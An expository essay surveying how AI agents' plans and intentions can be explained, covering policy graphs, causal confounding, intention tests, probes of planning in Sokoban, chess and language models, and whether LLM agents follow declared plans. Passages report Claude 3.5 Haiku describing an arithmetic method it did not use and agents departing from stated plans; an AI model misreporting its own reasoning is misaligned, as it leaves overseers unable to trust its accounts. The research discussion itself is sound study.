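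In this answer the mistake does little harm. No later step needs an onion in the pot, so someone who copied all four actions in an empty kitchen would still deliver the soup. The mistake would matter if the desire were to reach a state with an onion in the pot, because the program could then explain that the chef would start the next soup by walking towards the serving tile.

### Remedies and their costs

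The most direct remedy is to describe the state more fully. If the state includes the lock, the answer becomes "If the door is unlocked, I will press the handle", which is safe to copy. The graph still can't predict what would happen if someone pressed the handle of a locked door, because the record contains no such case.

Fuller descriptions also need more data. In Overcooked, adding the partner's direction and what it is holding multiplies the number of possible states by 32. The added facts helped when Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues let the graph play for the chef who had learned alongside the imitator. In the cramped kitchen, the pair's score fell by 61 points when the descriptions omitted the partner, but by only 7 when they included both facts, if the minus signs in the results again mean losses. However, the average uncertainty about an action's result rose from 0.52 to 0.90 bits, because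 each action now had more possible results.

Somebody also has to think of the missing fact and be able to observe it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) gives a method that uses observable proxies for a hidden state, provided that past and present observations contain enough information about that state. If a key usually hangs beside a door when the door is locked, the key might serve as a proxy, but many doors have no such clue.

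#### Trying the action

An experimenter can make the action independent of the lock by tossing a coin on each visit to decide whether to press the handle. After 100 presses, the estimated chance of the door opening will usually be within ten percentage points of the true 50%. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues similarly suggest that, for policy graphs, a program with access to the environment could visit situations and try actions missing from the record to learn P(s′ | do(a), s).

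Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, use trials to learn the preconditions and effects of an agent's actions. Their program chooses a starting state and a short plan, the agent carries out the plan in a simulator, and the program records how many steps succeeded and what state resulted. They contrast this with learning from observation alone. If a delivery robot has only encountered blue crates, an observer might conclude that it can deliver only blue crates, and a trial with a red crate would correct this.

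The number of trials grows with the size of the task. The program needed 17 queries for a planning problem with three actions and 535 for a card game with ten actions and many more possible facts. It also assumes that the agent can see the whole state and that every action always has the same result. The second assumption fails in Overcooked unless the model includes the partner's actions. Trials might also be dangerous in traffic, where one could involve failing to brake.

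An experimenter can learn more from a small number of trials by combining them with a large record of observations. Gasse and colleagues fit a single model to both, with a hidden variable that can influence the observed agent's choices but not the experimenter's. In two toy problems with 512 observations each, this method needed fewer trials to produce an accurate model than using the trials alone or pooling all the data as if there were no confounding.

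Even without trials, the record limits how wrong the answer can be. On half of the visits, the agent pressed the handle and the door opened, so an imposed press would have worked on those visits too. On the other half, it might always have worked or never. The true figure must therefore be between 50% and 100%. Gasse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which for a single action is

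P(a | s) · P(s′ | a, s) ≤ P(s′ | do(a), s) ≤ P(a | s) · P(s′ | a, s) + 1 − P(a | s)

A policy graph already contains every number in this formula, so a program could print the range beside each step, although small samples would add uncertainty. For longer plans, the range soon becomes too wide to be useful. If the agent took each of four actions only half the time, and each always had the same result, the plan's chance of success when imposed could be anywhere from 6% to 100%.

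#### Declaring the effects

A planning model specifies what each action changes, so it can separate the chef's effects from his partner's. Walking changes a chef's position, and "interact" adds an onion to the pot if he is holding one and the pot he faces isn't full. A program using these descriptions would attribute the onion to the partner. But a missing precondition, such as "the door is unlocked", would bring back the original error. Verma and Srivastava's trials are one way to check the descriptions, but the user still has to supply the vocabulary, and a program without a word for "locked" can't learn that the lock matters.

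#### Simulating what else could have happened

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a program that explains the decisions of a simulated self-driving car. CEMA goes back to a moment before the car acted, simulates 100 possible futures, and records whether the car took the same action in each one, how well the car did, and how the other vehicles behaved. In one scenario, the car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in and slows down. Across the simulated futures, changing lanes is associated with a shorter journey, and the car changes lanes more often when the other vehicle slows down.

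The causes it found matched experts' explanations in four scenarios, and it still picked out the main causes when one scenario was expanded to 20 vehicles. In a survey, 200 people rated its explanations at least as highly as the best ones written by other participants, although these ratings measure how good the explanations seem rather than whether the causes are right.

CEMA mostly looks for the causes of an action, whereas a how-to explanation needs the action's effects. It comes closest to measuring effects when it compares the car's average results in futures with and without the action. This comparison works like a randomised trial only if the simulated car's choice doesn't depend on what the other vehicles are about to do. Imposing the action in half of the simulations and an alternative in the other half would be safer for a how-to explanation. In Overcooked, a program could restart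 the game from the moment before the chef walks down, make him stay put, and check whether the pot still fills.

All of this depends on the simulator. Gyevnar and colleagues allow the simulator to be a model trained on observational data, but such a model can contain the same confounding as a policy graph. A simulator trained on the agent's 200 visits to the door would show it opening every time someone pressed the handle. The Overcooked game doesn't have this problem because its rules are part of the program.

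### When frequencies are enough

A defender of policy graphs could reply that prediction needs only frequencies, which is right as long as the agent keeps choosing its own actions in similar conditions. An observer who sees the agent reach for the handle should expect the door to open, and the graph's 100% is a better guide than the 50% from a coin-toss experiment. The 100% is also closer to what the agent expects, since the agent has already looked at the lock. The prediction about the pot likewise holds only while the chef has the same partner, or one who behaves the same way.

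Someone who copies the agent can wrongly expect the door to open, unless they can see what the agent saw and know to look for it. Software can make the same mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) examines sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a record, when they choose actions by predicting them. If such a model had learned from the visits to the door, it could press the handle, treat its own press as evidence that the door was unlocked, and confidently expect it to open. The proposed solution is for the model to treat its own actions as interventions, so that it learns about the door only from what happens next.

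An engineer who wants to correct the agent also needs to know what happens when an action is imposed on it. She might notice that the agent turns away from the door on half of its visits, even though pressing the handle has always worked. Reprogramming it to press the handle every time would make the agent perform worse. The frequencies can still help her find behaviour that needs investigating.

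Assigning blame or credit requires even more, because it concerns what would have happened on one particular occasion. Suppose trials show that the pot starts to fill half the time whether the chef walks down or stays put. His choice may never make a difference, or it may help in some games and hinder in just as many others. Both would produce the same averages. Pearl's essay *Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I Am Only a Half-Bayesian* includes attribution among the concepts that a probability distribution alone can't define. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that policy graphs can't be used to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. In Overcooked, an investigator could replay the game with the same partner and the same random numbers, changing only the chef's action. After a real road accident, she would have to rely on a model of the street, and errors in the model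 could make her verdict wrong.

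## Whether the agent itself holds the plan

A how-to explanation can misdescribe the agent even if every cause it states is genuine. "I will fetch a dish so that I can scoop out the soup" implies that the chef believes having a dish will let him scoop out the soup, and that he fetches it because of that belief. A chef trained by reinforcement learning may have learned only that heading for the dishes when a pot is ready leads to reward. He would take the same steps as a chef who held the belief, and an observer with a policy graph would explain both chefs in the same way.

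### Two views of belief and desire

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson argued that a person's beliefs and desires explain an action only if they caused it. Suppose a chef goes to the storeroom. He wants flour and believes it is there, but he also wants to get away from a colleague. Either reason would make sense of the trip, and he could have both but act on only one. For Davidson, the true explanation names the reason that caused him to go.

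Causation isn't enough, as Davidson showed ten years later with a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he didn't let go on purpose. On this view, a how-to explanation is right about an agent only if the agent has internal states that correspond to the desire and the believed transitions, and those states produce the steps in the right way, which Davidson despaired of defining exactly.

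Daniel Dennett required less in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). An observer taking this stance assumes that a system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that if the predictions are reliable, the system has those beliefs and desires, and nobody needs to find matching items inside it. In an earlier essay, he recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, even though nothing in the program stated such a rule.

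Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues are close to Dennett, since they judge the intentions they attribute by how often the attributions come true. One objection is that a plan an observer fits to an agent's behaviour may describe an agent that never plans. A chef could be controlled by a table with four rows, each pairing a kitchen state with one action from the four-step answer about serving soup. A policy graph would give that answer with complete certainty, even though the table contains no desire or transitions and no row depends on any other. If someone boarded up the serving tile, a chef who scooped out soup in order to serve it would stop scooping once he knew, but the chef controlled by the table would continue.

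Dennett could reply that the prediction about the table then fails, so the table never had the belief. The disagreement would then be only about the range of situations in which the predictions must succeed. Knowing whether the chef's first step depends on what he expects from the later ones helps an observer predict what he will do after the kitchen changes.

### The Ladder of Intentions

*Ladder of intentions* (2025), from the group behind policy graphs, proposes a single way to describe agents as different as BDI programs, reinforcement learning agents and language-model agents. It separates the statements an agent stores from the procedures that use them, and arranges both on levels.

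The lowest level of statements contains what the agent perceives, such as its position on a grid. A statement that refers to items on one level belongs at least one level higher. "Going up from (x, y) leads to (x, y + 1)" therefore belongs on the second level, because it relates perceptions to an action. If S₁ stands for the perceptions, S₂ for the second-level statements, and I₁ and I₂ for the procedures that use them, then

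action = I₁(S₁)

I₁ = I₂(S₂)

Here I₁ is the policy, and I₂ is whatever produced the policy, such as a planner or a learning algorithm. The series continues upwards until it reaches code the designer fixed. Each level is a cause of the one below, in keeping with Davidson's view. Montese is working on a third level, which would explain why an agent put one desire ahead of another, for example why a car gave up a lane change to stay safe.

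At each level, a questioner can ask what the agent intended, which beliefs made the action seem a way to achieve it, and where those beliefs came from. Suppose two chefs have each fetched a dish. One is a BDI agent whose programmer has also described the effects of actions. The other uses Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that stores a score for each action in each state.

| Question | BDI chef | Q-learning chef |
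|---|---|---|
| What was fetching the dish for? | Serving soup | Getting the highest expected reward |
| Which beliefs supported it? | With a dish, I can scoop out the soup | Fetching scores 14 here and waiting scores 9 |
| Where did they come from? | The programmer | Rewards in past games |

Both middle answers are second-level statements, but only the BDI chef's contains a transition. The Q-learning chef's score of 14 sums up how well things went after he fetched a dish, but doesn't record what happened. A how-to explanation of the Q-learning chef would therefore have to supply transitions that aren't in his score table.

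The ladder helps a questioner notice this gap but can't fill it. A policy graph fills it only with frequencies the observer has recorded. The upper levels also explain less once training has ended, because they then give the policy's history, which may not involve anything the agent consults when it acts. The developers accept that separating the levels makes little sense for a policy that never changes.

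### Granting the outcome in advance

Ward and colleagues define intention this way: an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the money were guaranteed. The destruction of the car is a side effect, because he would still want to start the fire if that were guaranteed.

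In the formal version, π is the agent's policy, π̂ is another policy it could have followed, U is its total utility, and Y is a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if, for some π̂,

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy this. The set is needed because people often act for several reasons at once. Alice might give to charity in order to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, though no single one of these would have persuaded her. The definition also restricts the fixing to particular circumstances, so that an agent doesn't get credit for an outcome on occasions when it would have happened anyway.

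Suppose serving a soup is worth 20 to a chef, and fetching a dish, scooping and serving each subtract 1. His plan is worth 17 and standing still is worth 0. If the soup were going to reach the customer anyway, standing still would be worth 20, so by this definition he intends to get the soup served. If a dish were going to appear in his hands, going straight to the pot would be worth 18, so he also intends to have a dish. But if the pot were going to end up empty anyway, standing still would be worth 0, so emptying the pot is a side effect.

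All these comparisons use the agent's own model of the world. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend that death, because in his model the pedestrian and his uncle were different people. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in its own model.

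An observer usually can't read that model, so they add a behavioural version, in which the observer fixes the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every such change to the environment and switches policies only for a strictly higher utility.

They apply the behavioural test to two agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right, past obstacles, to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so it hadn't been running there to get the coin. The other agent had trained with coins in many places. When the coin was at the start, this agent no longer headed for the end, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

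For the language model GPT-4, the intervention is a change in the prompt. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More probably, mentioning C-4 in English made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about or become more cautious. The added statement was meant only to grant the outcome, but it also changed the agent's beliefs or goals.

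The same kind of test can check a how-to explanation one step at a time. If a chef fetches a dish in order to scoop out soup, he should skip that step when someone hands him a dish. A chef who goes on wiping a clean counter isn't wiping it to get it clean. But a chef could pass the test without predicting anything, just by following two rules: go to the dishes when his hands are empty, and go to the pot when he has a dish. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may credit intentions to any system that adapts. Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it represents its steps in advance.

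### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a neural network that had learned to play without a built-in model of the game. They would call it a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted.

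The researchers looked for the plans using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never". The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others, where these probes did far better than probes given only the board.

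When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow is missing. The box arrows resemble believed transitions, because they predict how the agent's moves will affect the boxes. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a game, the arrows predicted what it later did more accurately, as one would expect if it were using the time to improve its plan.

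Next, the researchers changed the plans. They designed levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, and others with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the internal pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and a directional pattern at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with patterns from untrained probes.

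| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent's behaviour followed the edited plan, even though it was worse than the original. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. This makes it less likely that the "never" edit, which they repeated at every step, merely repelled the agent from the short route. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mostly of examples in which the arrows first follow a tempting but blocked route and then change to a longer one.

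Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. The network stores future pushes in particular memory channels, each for one direction. The connections between these channels encode how each action changes a position, so they form part of a learned transition model. These connections extend a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target. When the route runs into an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. A how-to explanation of this network could therefore take some of the believed transitions from the network itself.

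### A chess network that finds a plan and ignores it

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested the network alone, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single pass through its 15 layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker version could not. Each puzzle has one best line, consisting of the player's move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move.

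A probe could identify that next move in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same method on an untrained network. The researchers replaced the network's activity at the square where the next move would land with activity from a slightly different position. Doing this in the tenth layer lowered the odds of the correct *first* move by an average factor of about 6.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the activity at other squares had much less effect.

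They also found a single connection, out of about 1.5 million such connections, that often carries information from the square where the later move lands to the square where the first move lands. Cutting it reduced a 50% chance of playing the correct move to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. The network's choice of first move therefore depends on a representation of what it would do two moves later.

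Jenner and colleagues picked difficult puzzles and studied only one line of play in each. Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

A plan inside a network doesn't always determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same network would have chosen after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer, but another move did by the end. They repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. A probe could still identify the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and cutting the same connection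 still made the correct first move less likely.

Most of the forgotten solutions involve sacrificing a piece, and in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Yet in 97% of the puzzles, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning rates the position after the correct move higher. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to favor safe play, so they altered the activity in a late layer to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

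For a forgotten puzzle, a how-to explanation read from the middle layers would give a winning line that the network represents but doesn't play. It would pass the world test and fail the conduct test. A policy graph built from the network's games would make the opposite mistake, containing the quiet moves but not the winning line. The games would be more useful for predicting the network, but an engineer trying to improve it would learn more from the line it discarded.

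### Words chosen in advance

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, but it may settle on a later word before it gets there. Predicting that word from the model's internal activity is not enough to show this. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note that a probe could easily predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although the task needs no planning. They say a model plans a later word only if an internal representation of that word causes the model to write it (forward planning) and also shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning). *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which the words in between must change too.

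Hanna and Ameisen credit Lindsey and colleagues (2025) with the first causal evidence, from Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" had appeared at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted a pattern for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, and often rebuilt the whole line to fit. They found such patterns in only about half of the poems they examined.

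Smaller models show less of this planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The largest model chose "an" more than 80% of the time, while the smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the activity for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening it helped models that had chosen wrongly.

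In rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen models represented a rhyme before they reached it (forward planning) but hardly chose the earlier words to lead up to it (backward planning). When researchers edited the rhyme represented at the end of the first line, the second line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the edited model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the new wording it had written than after the original wording.

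*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows the risk of relying on probes alone. In large models from three families, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. The second line switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and the information at the line break seems to have been a copy that they didn't use. An explanation based on the probes alone would have identified their rhyme correctly but been wrong about how they produced it.

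As of late 2026, these models are all small or old. Planning increased with model size in the Qwen family, so its absence from the smaller models is weak evidence about current systems. Even the "rabbit" result falls well short of a how-to explanation. It shows that the model had a target word and wrote towards it, but not that it had a list of steps with an expected result for each.

### Plans that language-model agents write down

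A language-model agent can write out a plan in plain English before it acts. The plan then stays in the model's input for choosing its next action, so it can cause what follows. An explanation written afterwards can't cause the actions it explains, and it may be wrong even about a simple task. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one internal pathway and working out its last digit along another. When the model was asked how it got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

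In a small example, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", added that the user would do so only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write down its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it first needed to get the user to say "monkey", and hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user said "monkey", it moved on to "banana". Its actions matched its written plan, but the order of the steps was already in the prompt, so GPT-4 might have acted the same way without writing anything.

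*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) includes instructions for scoring how well an agent's actions match its declared plan. An evaluator splits the plan into steps the agent could carry out, ignoring general commentary, and checks a record of the agent's actions for evidence that it completed each step. Scores range from 0, for no meaningful match, to 3, for an almost complete one. If the agent openly revises its plan along the way, the evaluator uses the revised version.

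The instructions also forbid the evaluator to infer that a step took place because the task succeeded, or to give credit for a good plan. This keeps the conduct test separate from the world test. An agent that faithfully carries out a hopeless plan gets a high score, and one that solves the problem without following its plan gets a low score. Allowing revisions is fair to agents that respond to surprises, but it also makes a high score easier to get. An agent that rewrote its plan before every action could match the revised plan perfectly, even though an observer would have learned almost nothing from the original.

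An agent's actions can also match its plan by coincidence. A programming agent might plan to find a fault, reproduce it, change the code and run the tests, but most programming agents would do roughly that anyway. If an agent completes eight of ten planned steps, but would have completed seven of them without the plan, the plan accounts for only one. Researchers have to change the plan to find out how much it affects what the agent does.

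*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. The runs covered four models and eight variations of the plan in the instructions. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines from their training, which were often incomplete or unsuited to the task. The standard plan helped them fix more faults, and periodic reminders made them depart from it less, but agents given a poor plan did worse than those given none.

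The plan in the text therefore affects what these agents achieve. The reminders helped, which also shows that the agents were drifting away from the plan. Unlike a BDI agent, which works from a stored plan, a language model has the plan only as a passage of text, whose influence competes with that of everything else it has read and learned.

The experiment is limited evidence about how-to explanations because the researchers supplied the plans, and an agent may treat its own plan differently from an instruction. Success is also an indirect sign of whether the agent followed a plan, since a poor plan could hurt performance by distracting an agent that doesn't follow it. Montese raises the more general doubt that, because language models learn to predict text, the causal path from their inputs to their outputs may be too unreliable to support explanations by purpose.

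The Sokoban experiment suggests a more direct test. An agent in a kitchen could write a plan to fetch a dish from the left counter when an equally good dish is on the right. The experimenter would change "left" to "right" in the agent's plan and let it continue. If it usually went right, the written plan would be guiding its actions. If it still went left, something else would be determining its route, and the plan would be no better than an observer's guess, even if it had matched the agent's behaviour in every earlier game.

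## How-to answers compared with other forms of explanation

Suppose a chef in the cramped Overcooked kitchen is holding a dish and facing a pot of finished soup, with his partner near the dishes. The chef interacts with the pot. An observer could explain this action with a how-to sequence or in at least five other ways, each of which answers a different question.

### One action explained six ways

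A feature-based explanation gives the facts about the state that led to the action, such as "I had a dish and the pot was ready." A program can find them by changing one fact at a time and checking how often the agent makes the same choice. Suppose the chef interacts 75% of the time in this state, 5% when he has no dish, and 73% when his partner is holding an onion. The dish then scores 70 percentage points and the partner's onion 2. The scores help a listener predict when the chef will interact again, but they could be the same for a chef who wants to serve soup and one who only wants to empty the pot.

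A telic explanation would be "To serve soup." As Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) point out in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, a purpose stays informative when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed. Similarly, a listener who knows that the chef wants to serve soup can expect him to go around an obstacle, but can't tell which way he will go.

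The how-to explanation gives the chef's route. He will interact to get soup, go right and down until he can reach the serving tile, and interact again to deliver the soup. The listener can now predict each of his moves if he serves, but he does so only about half the time from this state.

A contrastive explanation compares the action with a named alternative, the foil. If someone asks why the chef scooped out the soup rather than leaving it to his partner, the chef can answer that he already had a dish and his partner didn't. If the question is why he scooped it out rather than waiting, he can answer that the soup was already finished. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the importance of the foil with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked him why he robbed banks, he replied, "That's where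 the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened if something had been different. It can change the circumstances, as in "If the soup had still been cooking, I would have waited", which is true or false depending on the chef's policy. It can also change the action, as in "If I hadn't interacted, the soup would have stayed in the pot", whose truth depends on the kitchen and the partner. Counterfactuals that change the circumstances usually don't imply a purpose, but Gyevnar and colleagues note that those that change the action can, because they mention the bad result the agent avoided.

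Finally, the chef could state a preference: "I would rather serve this soup myself than leave it to my partner." Researchers who study BDI agents call such preferences valuings, a term they take from Malle. A preference helps a listener predict what the agent will do whenever both options are open. This one would be misleading, because the chef leaves the delivery to his partner almost as often as he does it himself.

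| Form | Question answered | Information needed | What a listener can predict | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the state | Which facts led to this action? | The agent's choices in similar states | When it will do the same again | Agents with different aims can get the same explanation |
| End served | What is the action for? | A list of possible desires and evidence that the agent is pursuing one | That it will adapt if its usual route is blocked | It can credit a fixed routine with a purpose |
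| How-to sequence | How would the agent fulfil this desire? | Its plan or policy, and the effects of its actions | Its next few actions and their results | A lucky route can look like the expected one |
| Contrast | Why this action rather than that one? | The foil, and what choosing it would have required or led to | Its choice when the same difference comes up again | The listener may have had another foil in mind |
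| Counterfactual | What would have happened if something had been different? | The policy or the transitions in a case that didn't occur | When its behaviour, or the result, will change | The imagined change may be impossible or irrelevant |
| Preference | Which available option does the agent favour? | A ranking of the options, and which of them were open | Its choice between the same options | A habit or a lack of alternatives can look like a preference |

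### Contrasts built from plans

The forms overlap, and a program often needs a how-to answer to produce one of the others. For example, Krarup and colleagues answer contrastive questions about plans with a program that turns the user's question into a constraint, adds it to the planning problem, solves the new problem and compares the two plans.

If the user asks why the chef didn't leave the soup to his partner, the planner looks for a plan in which the chef may not scoop it out. Suppose he would then have to put his dish on the counter, and his partner would have to pick it up, walk to the pot, scoop out the soup and serve it. If this takes nine actions instead of four, the program compares the two how-to answers and gives the contrastive answer that leaving the soup to his partner would take five more actions.

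If the new plan is better than the original, Krarup and colleagues think the program should report this. If the planner finds no new plan, the program reports only that the search failed, since a planner with limited time can miss a plan that exists. Their interface highlights the actions that differ between the plans, but the user must work out why the differences matter.

A BDI agent's plan library already contains the alternatives, which allows a shortcut. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari use a version of the household robot that brings its owner beer. The owner asks why it ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge. Their method finds the plan that made the robot place the order, then searches the library for a plan that includes getting a beer. If there are several, it chooses the one whose conditions are most like those of the plan the robot used. It then lists the conditions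 that only the alternative requires and searches the log for the last event that made each one false. The answer is that the robot had noticed there was no beer in the fridge.

Davies and Esfandiari say that "beer is available in the fridge" is the only condition on the list. By their own definition, the list should also include "the robot isn't already holding a beer", which appears only in the alternative plan. The omission doesn't affect the answer, because that condition was true and so couldn't have ruled the plan out. But the method depends on finding a false condition. If both options had been open to the robot, the log would contain no such condition, and the answer would have to cite a preference.

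Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, covers both cases by starting from a full explanation and removing whatever doesn't bear on the foil. In his example, an agent fetches its own staff card in order to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann, who has a coffee machine in her office, was out
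- it preferred its own card to a colleague's
- it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop

A contrastive explanation of why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's needs only two parts of the full explanation: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. Winikoff compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees of goals and actions. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the contrastive one typically got no longer as the full one grew.

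The filter removes any goal that the action and the foil share. So if the Overcooked chef explains why he didn't leave the soup to his partner, he won't mention that it is for a customer. This suits a listener who already knows the game, but someone who has never seen it would learn who carries the soup without learning that it goes to a customer.

### What people ask about a plan

Krarup and colleagues also studied which questions people ask. They showed 15 people animations of three plans: a family crossing a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants, none of whom worked in planning, watched each video until they ran out of questions. They asked 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why", six with "what" and five with "how". The researchers classed 151 of the "why" questions as contrastive.

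The scarcity of "how" questions is only weak evidence against how-to explanations, because the participants had just watched every step of each plan and hardly needed to ask what the steps were. For two of the three videos, the instructions also limited them to questions about particular actions or decisions. The researchers interpreted the few "how" questions as requests to understand the planner itself, which makes them closer to "How do you work?" than to "How would you achieve this?"

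The most common type of question, with 75 examples, was why the plan included an action at all. The natural answer is often that a later step needs the action, and a program can find this dependency from the plan's causal links. Part of a how-to explanation can therefore answer many "why" questions.

Questions also change as people get to know a system. Krarup and colleagues describe a project to automate drilling in which users first asked general questions to check whether the planner's model was right. As they came to trust it, they asked more about particular actions and alternatives.

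People mostly want an explanation when something surprises them. In the household robot survey by Wang and colleagues, each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. The program they built from this result keeps a set of the actions a user expects to follow each action. If the robot's next action isn't in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set so it won't explain the same thing again. In Overcooked, a chef would explain his first trip to the dishes after filling a pot, but not later trips.

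### The goal or the next step

None of the studies that follow compares the other forms of explanation with a full how-to explanation, which gives both actions and expected changes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues ran no study with people and evaluated their policy graphs with metrics such as expected intention, which don't measure whether anyone understands the answers or benefits from them.

The closest test of how-to content is a small experiment by Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, reported in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (2010). They compared three ways of explaining the actions of an agent that makes pancakes. The explanations gave the goal directly above the action, the belief that made the action possible, or the next action or goal. For a chef fetching a dish, these would be "to serve soup", "the soup is ready" and "so that I can scoop out the soup".

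Thirty people, ten for each method, rated explanations of 11 actions for usefulness and naturalness. Explanations that gave the goal were rated slightly higher on average, but the best kind of explanation depended on the action. For three of the actions, giving the next step was better than giving the goal. Broekens and colleagues had expected the result to depend on whether an action was part of a fixed sequence, one of several in any order, or a choice between alternatives. The kind of action did affect the ratings, but not as they had predicted.

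The participants also composed their own explanations from the agent's goals, beliefs and actions. The explanation of every action seemed to need at least one element besides the action's goal. For an action in a fixed sequence, this was the condition that made the action possible. For a choice between alternatives, participants tended to want the conditions for both the action and the goal above it.

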